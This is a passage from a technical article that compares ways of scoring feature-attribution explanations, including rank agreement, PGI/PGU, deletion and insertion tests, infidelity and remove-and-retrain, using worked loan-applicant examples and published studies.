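On every metric, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither of the first two agreed with either of the others. The first two measure slopes and the others measure contributions, so a good part of the disagreement probably comes from explainers measuring different things.

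Disagreement was worse on AG News, a collection of news texts that a neural network sorted into four topics. Each word was a feature, and k was 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Feature agreement between the gradient and Gradient × Input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

Rank agreement is this low partly because the metric is strict. Suppose two explanations have the same order except that one inserts an extra feature at the top. Every other feature moves down one place, so rank agreement is 0, even though at k = 5 the two share four of their top five features. Krishna and colleagues also define weighted rank agreement, a softer version in which each shared feature scores 1 − d/k, where d is the difference between its two ranks. In this example each shared feature scores 0.8, so weighted rank agreement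 is 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64. On COMPAS, agreement was higher under the weighted version.

To check whether the metrics capture what people see as disagreement, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to another 25 people, about half from industry and half from academia. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, while all those who compared it with Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed, which fits the scores. But 68% of the responses were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree", even though the researchers had chosen the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of explainers. Rank correlation ignores signs and sizes, which were visible in the charts, so it probably didn't capture some of what people noticed.

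This is reasonable support for using several of the metrics to describe disagreement, but it isn't evidence for or against using them to measure correctness, as OpenXAI does.

### The objection that the metrics ignore the input and the model

Rawal and colleagues argue that the six metrics are unsuitable for judging local explanations. They propose principles for evaluation metrics and say the six metrics violate two of them. *Local contextualization* requires that a metric not always give the best score to an unchanged explanation when the input changes. *Model relativism* sets the same requirement for when the model changes.

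Rawal and colleagues give the example of a linear model with two features, whose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are the reference for every input. Any explanation with two positive importances, the first larger than the second, gets a perfect score, whether it is (0.7, 0.3) or (100, 0.001). The formulas are symmetric, so the scores also stay the same if the explanation is fixed and the model's weights change to (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). The first weight is 99 times the second in one of these models and almost equal to it in another. Rawal and colleagues call it absurd for a metric to give the same score for such different models.

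The example is right, but it mixes two problems. The reference is the same for every input, and the formulas discard magnitudes. The large range of explanations with equal scores comes entirely from discarding magnitudes. Rawal and colleagues present this range as a violation of local contextualization, but it would exist even for a single input, or if every input had its own reference.

Using a constant reference can by itself make an explainer's score vary between applicants. A second loan applicant with the values (1.5, −0.5, 0.2, 1.0) has contributions of (1.20, 0.30, 0.06, 0.10), which rank 1, 2, 4, 3. Their rank correlation with the coefficients is 0.8, compared with −0.4 for the first applicant. An explainer that returns contributions is correct for both applicants, but it scores higher on the second because that applicant is far from average on the feature with the largest weight.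 Its average score over a dataset would depend on how many applicants are like that.

If the evaluator instead uses each applicant's contributions as the reference, the explainer scores 1 for both applicants, and the coefficient explanation scores 0.8 and −0.4. The highest-scoring explanation now differs between applicants, as local contextualization requires. The six formulas haven't changed, so the violation came from the reference.

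It is also debatable whether a constant reference is always a fault, because the slopes of a linear model are the same for every input. Local contextualization is a sensible requirement for contributions and for the slopes of a nonlinear model, but not for the slopes of a linear one.

The case for a violation of model relativism is weaker still when the coefficients are the reference. If the weights 0.7 and 0.3 trade places, the reference's ranking reverses, and an explanation that had a rank correlation of 1 now has −1. The metrics respond to changes in the model that alter the order or signs of the weights, but not to other changes. They therefore lose information, but they do not *always* score the same explanation highest. The principle applies in full to human annotations, which stay the same whichever model classifies the input, as Rawal and colleagues point out. Their summary table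 marks all six formulas as failing both principles, although whether a formula fails depends on the reference an evaluator uses.

### References that vary with the input

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, built a reference that varies with the input. They took the log odds of a logistic regression's output, log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the S-shaped curve and recovers the weighted sum. Each term in the sum, a weight times a feature's value, is that feature's importance for the input. In their example, both features have a weight of 0.422 and the input is (1, 0). The features matter equally to the model as a whole, but the reference for this input is (0.422, 0) because the second feature adds nothing to the sum. They did the same for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose log odds are also a sum with one term per feature.

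This removes the constant reference but makes the reference depend on a baseline again, which is zero here and the feature's average for SHAP. The two baselines differ for categories that the dataset encodes as zeros and ones, so even exact SHAP values can score below the maximum. Changing the scale of the features moves the zero, which changes the reference. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled numerical features to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising them, LIME's average rank correlation on logistic regression fell from 0.497 to 0.15, while the models' accuracy barely changed. They don't identify the cause, and the shifted zero can't fully explain the drop, because SHAP's average stayed at about 0.40.

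Using a varying reference also doesn't account for magnitudes if the evaluator compares ranks. For the first loan applicant, an explanation of (0.01, 0.03, 9, −0.02) has the same order and signs as the contributions, so it gets perfect scores on all six metrics. Yet it makes feature 3 look 300 times as important as feature 2, when its contribution is five times as large.

### Distances between the values

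An evaluator who cares about magnitudes can compare the importances directly, as Carmichael and Scheirer do with Euclidean distance and cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the importances, so it reflects any difference in size. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two explanations, treated as vectors, so it depends on the relative importances of the features but not on their overall scale.

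The next table keeps the explanation fixed at (0.7, 0.3) and compares it with the weights of each model that Rawal and colleagues used.

| Model's weights | Each of the six agreement metrics | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.077 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.070 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.002 |

Both distances identify the model that the explanation matches, so the objection to the agreement metrics does not apply to them. Cosine distance hardly separates (0.7, 0.3) from (0.02, 0.01), because the first weight is roughly twice the second in both. This is a defect only if the user needs to know how large the effects are, rather than just how they compare.

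A constant reference is still a problem when the comparison uses distances. If the coefficients are the reference for every loan applicant, the coefficient explanation always has a distance of 0, and the contribution explanation has a Euclidean distance of 1.08 for the first applicant and 1.01 for the second. Avoiding both problems requires a reference that varies with the input and a comparison that uses the values. Carmichael and Scheirer's evaluation of additive models has both.

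The data scientists' reason for distrusting values still applies, but less strongly than it did for two arbitrary explainers, because an evaluator who knows what the reference measures can first convert the explanation to the same units, as Carmichael and Scheirer do for LIME and SHAP. Without that step, Euclidean distance can be misleading. If the lender's model used the S-shaped curve to turn the first applicant's score of 0.70 into a probability, the gradient of the probability would be 0.22 times the weights. Its cosine distance from the weights would be 0, but its Euclidean distance would be 0.82, not far below the contribution explanation's 1.08.

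Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation for this reason, and because users often see only a short ranked list, which stays the same when small changes in value don't alter the order. In their example, the reference is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) and the explanation is (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). The explanation reverses the order of the features, so the rank correlation is −1, yet the cosine similarity is 0.81, which looks like a good match.

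The choice of agreement measure can change which explainer ranks first. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP across 20 datasets with local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. On logistic regression, permutation importance was the most accurate by rank correlation, averaging 0.55 against 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP, but LIME was the most accurate by both Euclidean and cosine similarity. Carmichael and Scheirer found that LIME and MAPLE, another explainer that fits local linear models, swapped ranks on their synthetic formulas when the measure changed from cosine to Euclidean distance.

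Distances can also hide changes that users would notice. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and input, changing only the random sample of data that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. For one applicant whom a credit model rejected with high confidence, the top three features in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Across their datasets, Euclidean distance often made the explanations look stable even though the top-ranked features changed substantially. When several features have nearly equal importance, a tiny change in the values can reorder them.

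It is less clear that a reordering like this is a serious error. If two features contribute 0.31 and 0.30, an explanation that swaps them is almost right about the model, and a rank metric exaggerates the mistake. But order matters more than the values when a lender must list the principal reasons for a rejection, because the swap might change the list sent to the applicant. Schwarzschild and colleagues needed a single measure of agreement to train on, and they combined Spearman's correlation of the ranks with Pearson's correlation of the values because they decided that neither was enough alone. They had constructed one pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of 1 and very different ranks, and another with a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

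## Scoring an explanation by perturbing features

Every agreement score needs a reference explanation, and nobody has a good one for most neural networks. With sensitivity metrics, the evaluator instead changes input features, runs the model again and measures how much the output moves. If an explanation ranks glucose and body-mass index highest for a diabetes prediction, changing those two measurements should move the output a lot, and changing the other six should barely move it.

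### How PGI and PGU work

Agarwal and colleagues compute the prediction gap on important features (PGI) as follows:

1. Rank the features by the size of their importances, ignoring sign, and take the top k.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise (random amounts from a normal distribution centred on zero) to those k features, and leave the others alone.
3. Run the model on the altered input x′ and record |f(x) − f(x′)|, the absolute change in output.
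4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the changes.
5. Do all of this for every k, plot the averages against k and take the area under the curve.

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same steps, except that the noise goes on every feature outside the top k.

A good explanation has a high PGI, meaning that the model reacts to the features ranked highest, and a low PGU, meaning that the explanation hasn't left out anything the model reacts to. If three features matter equally, for example, any two of them will give a high PGI at k = 2, but the PGU will also be high because the third is outside the top two.

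Because this procedure needs no reference, an explanation can score well even if human annotators would mark it down, such as one that exposes the diabetes model's reliance on the patient's record number. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued for tests of this kind in *RISE*, using the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road it is on. Altering the road pixels would show that the classifier relies on them.

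The evaluator still has to decide how to alter the features, and this choice matters about as much as the choice of a reference.

### PGI and PGU for the loan applicant

The lender's model is f(x) = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1x₄, and the applicant's score is 0.70. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and k = 2.

The coefficient explanation ranks features 1 and 2 highest. If the noise adds ε₁ and ε₂ to them, the score changes by 0.8ε₁ − 0.6ε₂. This change is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.1. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, so PGI is 0.080. Noise on features 3 and 4 changes the score much less, giving a PGU of 0.80 × 0.1 × √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.025.

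The contribution explanation ranks features 3 and 2 highest. Its PGI is 0.80 × 0.1 × √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.054, and its PGU, with the noise on features 1 and 4, is 0.064. It therefore does worse on both metrics, and the same is true for every k below 4:

| k | PGI, coefficient explanation | PGI, contribution explanation | PGU, coefficient explanation | PGU, contribution explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
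| 1 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.078 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.052 |

A random ranking would average 0.062 on PGI and 0.041 on PGU, so the contribution explanation again does worse than chance.

For a linear model with this kind of noise, the squares of PGI and PGU at a given k always add up to the same total (0.0070 here), so each metric determines the other. A good PGU therefore adds no evidence for the explanation beyond what PGI already provides.

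PGI here depends only on the weights of the features that receive noise, not on the applicant's own values, so every applicant would give the same result and the best ranking is always the ranking by weight. Similarly, when the noise is small, a curved model's output changes by approximately the sum of each feature's gradient times its noise, so the ranking with the highest PGI is the ranking by size of gradient. PGI with small noise is therefore close to a ground-truth metric with the gradient as its reference. The evaluator never has to compute the gradient, but the metric is just as unfair to explainers that return contributions.

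### Replacing features by their averages

Now suppose the evaluator replaces features with their averages, which are all zero here, instead of adding noise. Replacing the coefficient explanation's top two features lowers the score by 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. Replacing the contribution explanation's top two lowers it by 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, which leaves the applicant almost exactly average.

| Change to the input | Change in score, coefficient explanation | Change in score, contribution explanation |
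|---|---|---|
| Noise on the top two features | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Noise on the other two | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| Top two replaced by averages | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Other two replaced by averages | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The winner reverses on both tests. (The 0.02 in the last row is so small partly because features 1 and 4 pull in opposite directions, by 0.08 and −0.10, and nearly cancel. Averaging over random noise doesn't allow this kind of cancellation.)

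Both results are correct because the two changes test different things. Adding the same small amount of noise to each feature tests how much the output changes per unit change in that feature, which the coefficients describe. Replacing a feature with its average tests how much of this applicant's score comes from their value differing from the average, which the contributions describe.

The two kinds of explanation have different units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, a rate has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. The paper's example is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The rates for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, but the values of their terms are 0 and 1, so each kind of explanation gives all the importance to the feature that the other ignores.

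Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved several results that make the same point for models in general. Their metric, infidelity, measures how badly an explanation predicts changes in the output. If the evaluator changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If they set one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation, once multiplied by the feature's value, is the resulting change in output, which is what the occlusion method calculates. If they set random groups of features to a baseline, with the right probabilities for each group size, the best explanation is the Shapley value, again after multiplication. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues conclude that people should not compare rates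 with contributions.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that replacing pixels with their average hardly changes those already near it, so the information in them may survive. Feature 1 of the loan applicant is an example. It has the largest weight in the model, but the applicant's value is 0.1, so replacing it moves the score by only 0.08. That small change is misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the model relies on feature 1, but correct if they want to know why this applicant scored above average.

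### Blindness to sign

PGI and PGU don't depend on the signs of the importances. Flipping every sign in the coefficient explanation gives (−0.8, 0.6, −0.3, −0.1), which is wrong about the direction of every effect. The magnitudes don't change, so the same top-k features receive the noise and PGI is still 0.080. Sign agreement with the true coefficients, however, would fall from 1 to 0.

This is because the ranking discards the signs of the importances, and the absolute value in step 3 removes the direction of the change in output. Recording the direction would be of little use with symmetric noise, which raises a feature as often as it lowers it.

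PGI cannot distinguish between two explanations of a loan denial that differ only in the sign they give to a bankruptcy, which is a serious gap in practice. Anyone who uses PGI to choose an explainer for such decisions needs to check the signs separately. The simplest check is to change a feature in a known direction and see whether the output rises or falls.

### Related metrics and what they use

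An explanation gives the top-k features, their order, their signs and their sizes. The best-known perturbation metrics differ in how much of this information they use. In the formulas below, f is the model's output for the prediction being explained, T is the set of top-k features, φᵢ is the importance of feature i, and "without" means that the evaluator has deleted the features or replaced them with a neutral value.

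| Metric | Formula | Better score | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | average absolute change in f with noise on T | high | set; order if averaged over k |
| PGU | average absolute change in f with noise outside T | low | set; order if averaged over k |
| Deletion | average over k of f(x without T) | low | order, and sign through the order |
| Insertion | average over k of f(x with only T) | high | order, and sign through the order |
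| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without T) | high | set, and sign through the choice of T; order if averaged over k |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(x with only T) | low | set, and sign through the choice of T; order if averaged over k |
| Sensitivity-n | correlation between the sum of φᵢ over S and f(x) − f(x without S), for sets S of n features | high | relative sizes and signs |
| Infidelity | average of (Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², where Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature i | low | sizes and signs |

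### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the deletion and insertion metrics for images. In deletion, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the explanation is good, the probability drops early, so the area under the curve is small. In insertion, the evaluator starts from a featureless image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good explanation then makes the probability rise early, which gives a large area.

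For these metrics, Shanklin and colleagues rank features by signed importance, so features that count against the prediction come last. This makes sense because deletion measures how much the output falls, and removing such a feature raises it.

The loan applicant's contributions are 0.60 for feature 3, 0.12 for feature 2, 0.08 for feature 1 and −0.10 for feature 4. Replacing the features by their averages in that order takes the score from 0.70 to 0.10, −0.02, −0.10 and 0, an average of −0.005. The signed coefficients put the features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, which takes the score to 0.62, 0.02, 0.12 and 0, an average of 0.19. The contribution explanation does better because its average is lower, as it should be on a test that replaces features. Flipping all its signs would reverse the order and raise the average to 0.53, so deletion detects this error, which PGI misses.

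The deletion score doesn't detect every sign error. Changing feature 4's importance from −0.10 to 0.01 would make its sign wrong but leave it ranked last, so the score would stay the same.

Signed ranking also changes the comparison at a single k. The coefficient explanation's top two features become 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, and replacing them lowers the score by 0.68 rather than 0.20. This is nearly as large as the contribution explanation's drop of 0.72. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the ranking rule.

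Gevaert and colleagues note that restoring the k most important features to a blank input gives the same result as removing all the others from the full input. If the evaluator goes through all the features with the same neutral values, insertion is therefore equivalent to a deletion test that removes the *least* important features first. But Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing at most 15% of the pixels, because the altered images become less and less like the data. With this limit, deletion and insertion examine quite different images.

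*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the image being explained, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also finds that sharp maps concentrated on a few pixels score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore useful secondary details early. This explains why RISE, the explainer that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with the two metrics, does well on insertion, while the paper's own explainer does best on deletion.

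Both metrics track only the probability of the original class, which can fall a long way before the model's prediction changes. Gevaert and colleagues add a variant called minimal subset, which counts how many of the top features the evaluator must remove before the model predicts a different class. This count is easier to explain to a user, but it doesn't capture anything that happens after the prediction changes.

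### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the evaluator deletes the words selected as important. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator keeps only those words, so a lower value is better. If an explainer scores every word, the evaluator selects the top-scoring words, taking as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. To avoid depending on a single cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues also average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

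Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when words interact. Suppose a film review contains "dreadful" and "boring", and either word is enough for the model to call the review negative. If an explanation selects only "dreadful", deleting it changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for an irrelevant word. But the model still predicts negative from "dreadful" alone, so sufficiency is also 0, which is a very good score. Now suppose the model needs both words of "not bad" to call a review positive. An explanation that selects only "not" scores well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

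For a model without interactions, one metric determines the other. With averages as the neutral values and the usual ranking by size, the loan applicant's coefficient explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.50, while the contribution explanation has 0.72 and −0.02. Both pairs sum to 0.70, the applicant's score. The negative sufficiency means that features 3 and 2 alone would give a slightly higher score than the full application, because the other two features together lower it.

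DeYoung and colleagues' results show what perturbation adds to a comparison with human annotations. On film reviews, they compared LIME, the gradient, random importances and attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. They measured agreement with the annotators by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is larger when the words the annotators marked have higher importances.

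| Source of importances | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators, and LIME barely beat random importances. But deleting the words LIME picked lowered the model's confidence the most, and keeping only those words preserved it best. Human agreement alone would have put LIME last of the three methods. As with the agreement metrics, the random row is a baseline for the other scores.

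### Testing the sizes of the importances

All the metrics so far would give the explanations (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (800, −6, 5, 4) the same score. Sensitivity-n and infidelity also test whether the importance values predict how the model's output changes when features are perturbed.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines a property called Sensitivity-n, which is unrelated to max sensitivity. An explanation satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the sum of their importances equals the fall in output when the evaluator removes them all. No explanation can satisfy this for every n if features interact. For example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the neutral value. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. Occlusion gives each feature an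 importance of 1, which is right for each one separately but adds up to 2 for the pair. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, which is right for the pair but too low for each feature separately.

Ancona and colleagues therefore draw 100 random sets of n features and measure the correlation between each set's total importance and the fall in output when it is removed. On image classifiers, occlusion did best for small sets but steadily worse as the sets grew, and Integrated Gradients did better for large ones. A deletion test on a handwritten zero showed the same pattern. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. This suggests that neither explainer is more faithful to the model at every scale.

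For the loan applicant, the contribution explanation has a correlation of 1 for n = 1, 2 or 3, and the coefficient explanation has a correlation of 0.11. Flipping every sign would turn the 1 into −1. But adding the same amount to every importance doesn't change the correlation, because with n fixed, every sum shifts equally. The explanation (1.08, 1.12, 1.60, 0.90) would therefore also score 1, although it gives feature 4 the wrong sign and makes all four features look important.

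Infidelity has no such loophole in its basic form, because it measures the squared error of each predicted change. But its formula multiplies each importance by the amount of the perturbation, and so treats the importance as a rate. On a linear model, the coefficient explanation has an infidelity of 0 for every perturbation, including replacement by averages. The contribution explanation has an infidelity of 0.012 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on all four features, because its numbers are not rates.

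Yeh and colleagues describe a conversion for this case. When the evaluator replaces features with a baseline, a contribution should already equal the change in output, so the multiplication is unnecessary. If the evaluator replaces one feature at a time and compares each importance directly with the change in output, the contribution explanation scores 0 and the coefficient explanation scores 0.29.

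Explainers also return numbers on different scales, so Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each explanation by the constant that makes its predictions fit best. This is reasonable if users care only about relative importance, but the constant can be negative. If every sign in an explanation is wrong, a negative constant corrects them all, so infidelity, like PGI, cannot detect a complete reversal.

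A metric that uses more of the explanation can't simply replace the others, as a constructed example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. A model has four features and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, more than the 14 from removing features 1 and 2 together.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
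|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. Infidelity here tests one feature at a time, so the first explanation scores perfectly, even though it doesn't show that features 3 and 4 are almost indispensable as a pair.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten perturbation metrics into four that use the sizes of the importances and six that use only their order. It proves that an explanation with the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets would also be the best on all six order-based metrics. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, but none does in Shanklin and colleagues' example. The single removals there require importances that decrease from feature 1 to feature 4, so features 1 and 2 must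 have a larger total than features 3 and 4, but the removals in pairs require features 3 and 4 to have the larger total.

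## How perturbation scores go wrong

A low PGI may mean the explanation is poor, but the test itself can also cause it. The noise may suit one kind of explanation better than another, the altered inputs may be unlike real ones, or one feature may make up for the loss of another. A random explanation that scores as well as a real one is a warning sign.

### Settings that change the winner

Barr and colleagues computed PGI for a neural network trained on spambase, a dataset of emails labelled as spam or not. They explained its predictions using Integrated Gradients with four baselines: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, five emails of the opposite class, and the five most similar emails. For comparison, they included explanations made of random numbers.

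In Barr and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian noise, the opposite-class baseline had the highest PGI for k up to 11, the training sample for k from 12 to 41, and the median for larger k. Any of the three could therefore have ranked first in a study that reported a single k, and no theory establishes which k to use. At the k that Barr and colleagues chose for comparison, random explanations scored higher than those with the median baseline. The ranking of the baselines also changed when they switched from Gaussian noise to a marginal perturbation, which draws replacement values from the data.

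Barr and colleagues took the random explanations' success as a sign that Gaussian noise was the worse choice here. That seems right, but the random explanations' success doesn't show that the median explanations were bad. Integrated Gradients returns contributions, which can score below chance under small noise even when they are correct, as the loan applicant's contributions did.

Perturbing features fairly is also hard when some are continuous and others are discrete. Barr and colleagues add noise to the continuous ones and flip the discrete ones with a probability of 0.3. Suppose a model is f(x) = 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is standardised and x₂ is either 0 or 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on x₁ changes the output by 0.064 on average, while flipping x₂ 30% of the time changes it by 0.15. At k = 1, PGI therefore gives a higher score to an explanation that ranks x₂ first. With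 an equally valid flip rate of 10%, the average change from x₂ falls to 0.05, and an explanation that ranks x₁ first scores higher.

Categorical features with several values cause more trouble, because models often receive them as a set of yes/no columns, one for each value. Changing only one column can produce a loan applicant with two occupations or none. Barr and colleagues saw this problem in a related test, which perturbs features from most to least important and tracks the model's performance. Performance should fall steadily, but it went up and down when the columns were perturbed separately. Treating each category as a single feature brought the curves closer to the expected steady fall.

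The width of the noise can matter even when all the features are continuous. Rawal and colleagues describe data in four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (2, 2), x₁ should rank first, since the output changes only if the noise pushes x₁ below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the altered points fall in the empty space between clusters. Rawal and colleagues conclude that choosing the right width requires already knowing which explanation is correct.

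This conclusion is a little too strong. The problem is worst when the metric uses the model's yes/no decision, since a probability would usually move slightly even under small noise. Replacing x₁ with a value drawn from the data would also work here. About half the draws would come from the clusters on the left and flip the output, giving a PGI of about 0.5. Nearly all the altered points would land inside a real cluster. This works only because x₁ and x₂ are nearly unrelated in these data. When features are correlated, independent draws produce combinations that never occur.

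### Inputs unlike the data

An off-manifold input is an artificial input unlike anything in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's output on such an input as extrapolation, because training did not constrain the model's output there.

Suppose a dataset records each patient's weight in both kilograms (x₁) and pounds (x₂). After standardisation the two values are always equal, so the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 6x₁ − 5x₂ give the same output for every real patient. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x₁ alone changes f by 0.08 on average and g by 0.48. The noise gives each patient two different weights, which is impossible, and the scores differ only because the models respond differently to these inputs.

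To rule this out, Rawal and colleagues propose a principle of *on-manifold evaluation*, which says that changing a model's predictions only on off-manifold inputs should not change an explanation's score. The example of f and g shows that PGI and PGU violate this principle.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The model g does use both columns, and a typing error in one of them would change its output greatly. A developer checking for this would want a score that distinguishes f from g. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the artificial samples that explainers such as LIME use. Their suitability depends on the task, because a method may explore unusual inputs on purpose, for instance to test robustness. The paper also distinguishes broken relationships between features from impossible values, two problems that people tend to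 confuse. Sampling features independently breaks the relationships between them, and preserving their correlations reduces this. But even correlated Gaussian samples often gave negative values to census variables that cannot be negative.

The effect is large enough to worry most users, who want to know how a model treats real cases. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Yet a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so most of the original fall came from their being unlike the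 images the first classifier was trained on.

Random maps can look good in a deletion test. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) found that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels could change a classifier's prediction while most of the picture was still recognisable. Tests that used these perturbations often failed to separate real explanations from random ones.

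### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) as a repair:

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explainer.
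5. Repeat for several shares, from 10% to 90%, training five models each time to average out chance.

The altered images now resemble the model's training data, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic explainer did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

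But ROAR measures the accuracy of a different model from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The diabetes model, for example, relies on the patient's record number. If an explainer correctly ranks the record number first, ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which can learn to use glucose instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the explainer gets a poor score even though its ranking was correct.

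An artificial test in the same paper has this problem too, although Hooker and colleagues present it as evidence for retraining. They generated data with 16 features that shared a large random disturbance, and only four of the features carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features were removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But the original model did depend on the uninformative features, because the best linear model generally gives them non-zero weights to subtract the shared disturbance from the other four. A retrained model can manage with the four informative features alone, so ROAR correctly shows which features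 carry information about the label, but not which ones the original model used.

ROAR also cannot score a single explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR tests which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction.

The pattern of removed pixels can also distort the score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, so ROAR covers it with a patch of uniform colour. The retrained model can then tell which side the object was on from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

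Other patterns raise the score undeservedly. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a dataset of birds, neither of which used the model. Retrained models were right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed one randomly placed rectangle, probably because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than a whole missing part, such as the head. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real explainers, which groups the removed pixels together. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A sharp fall in accuracy after retraining is therefore not good evidence that an explainer has found what the model uses.

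### Repairs that avoid full retraining

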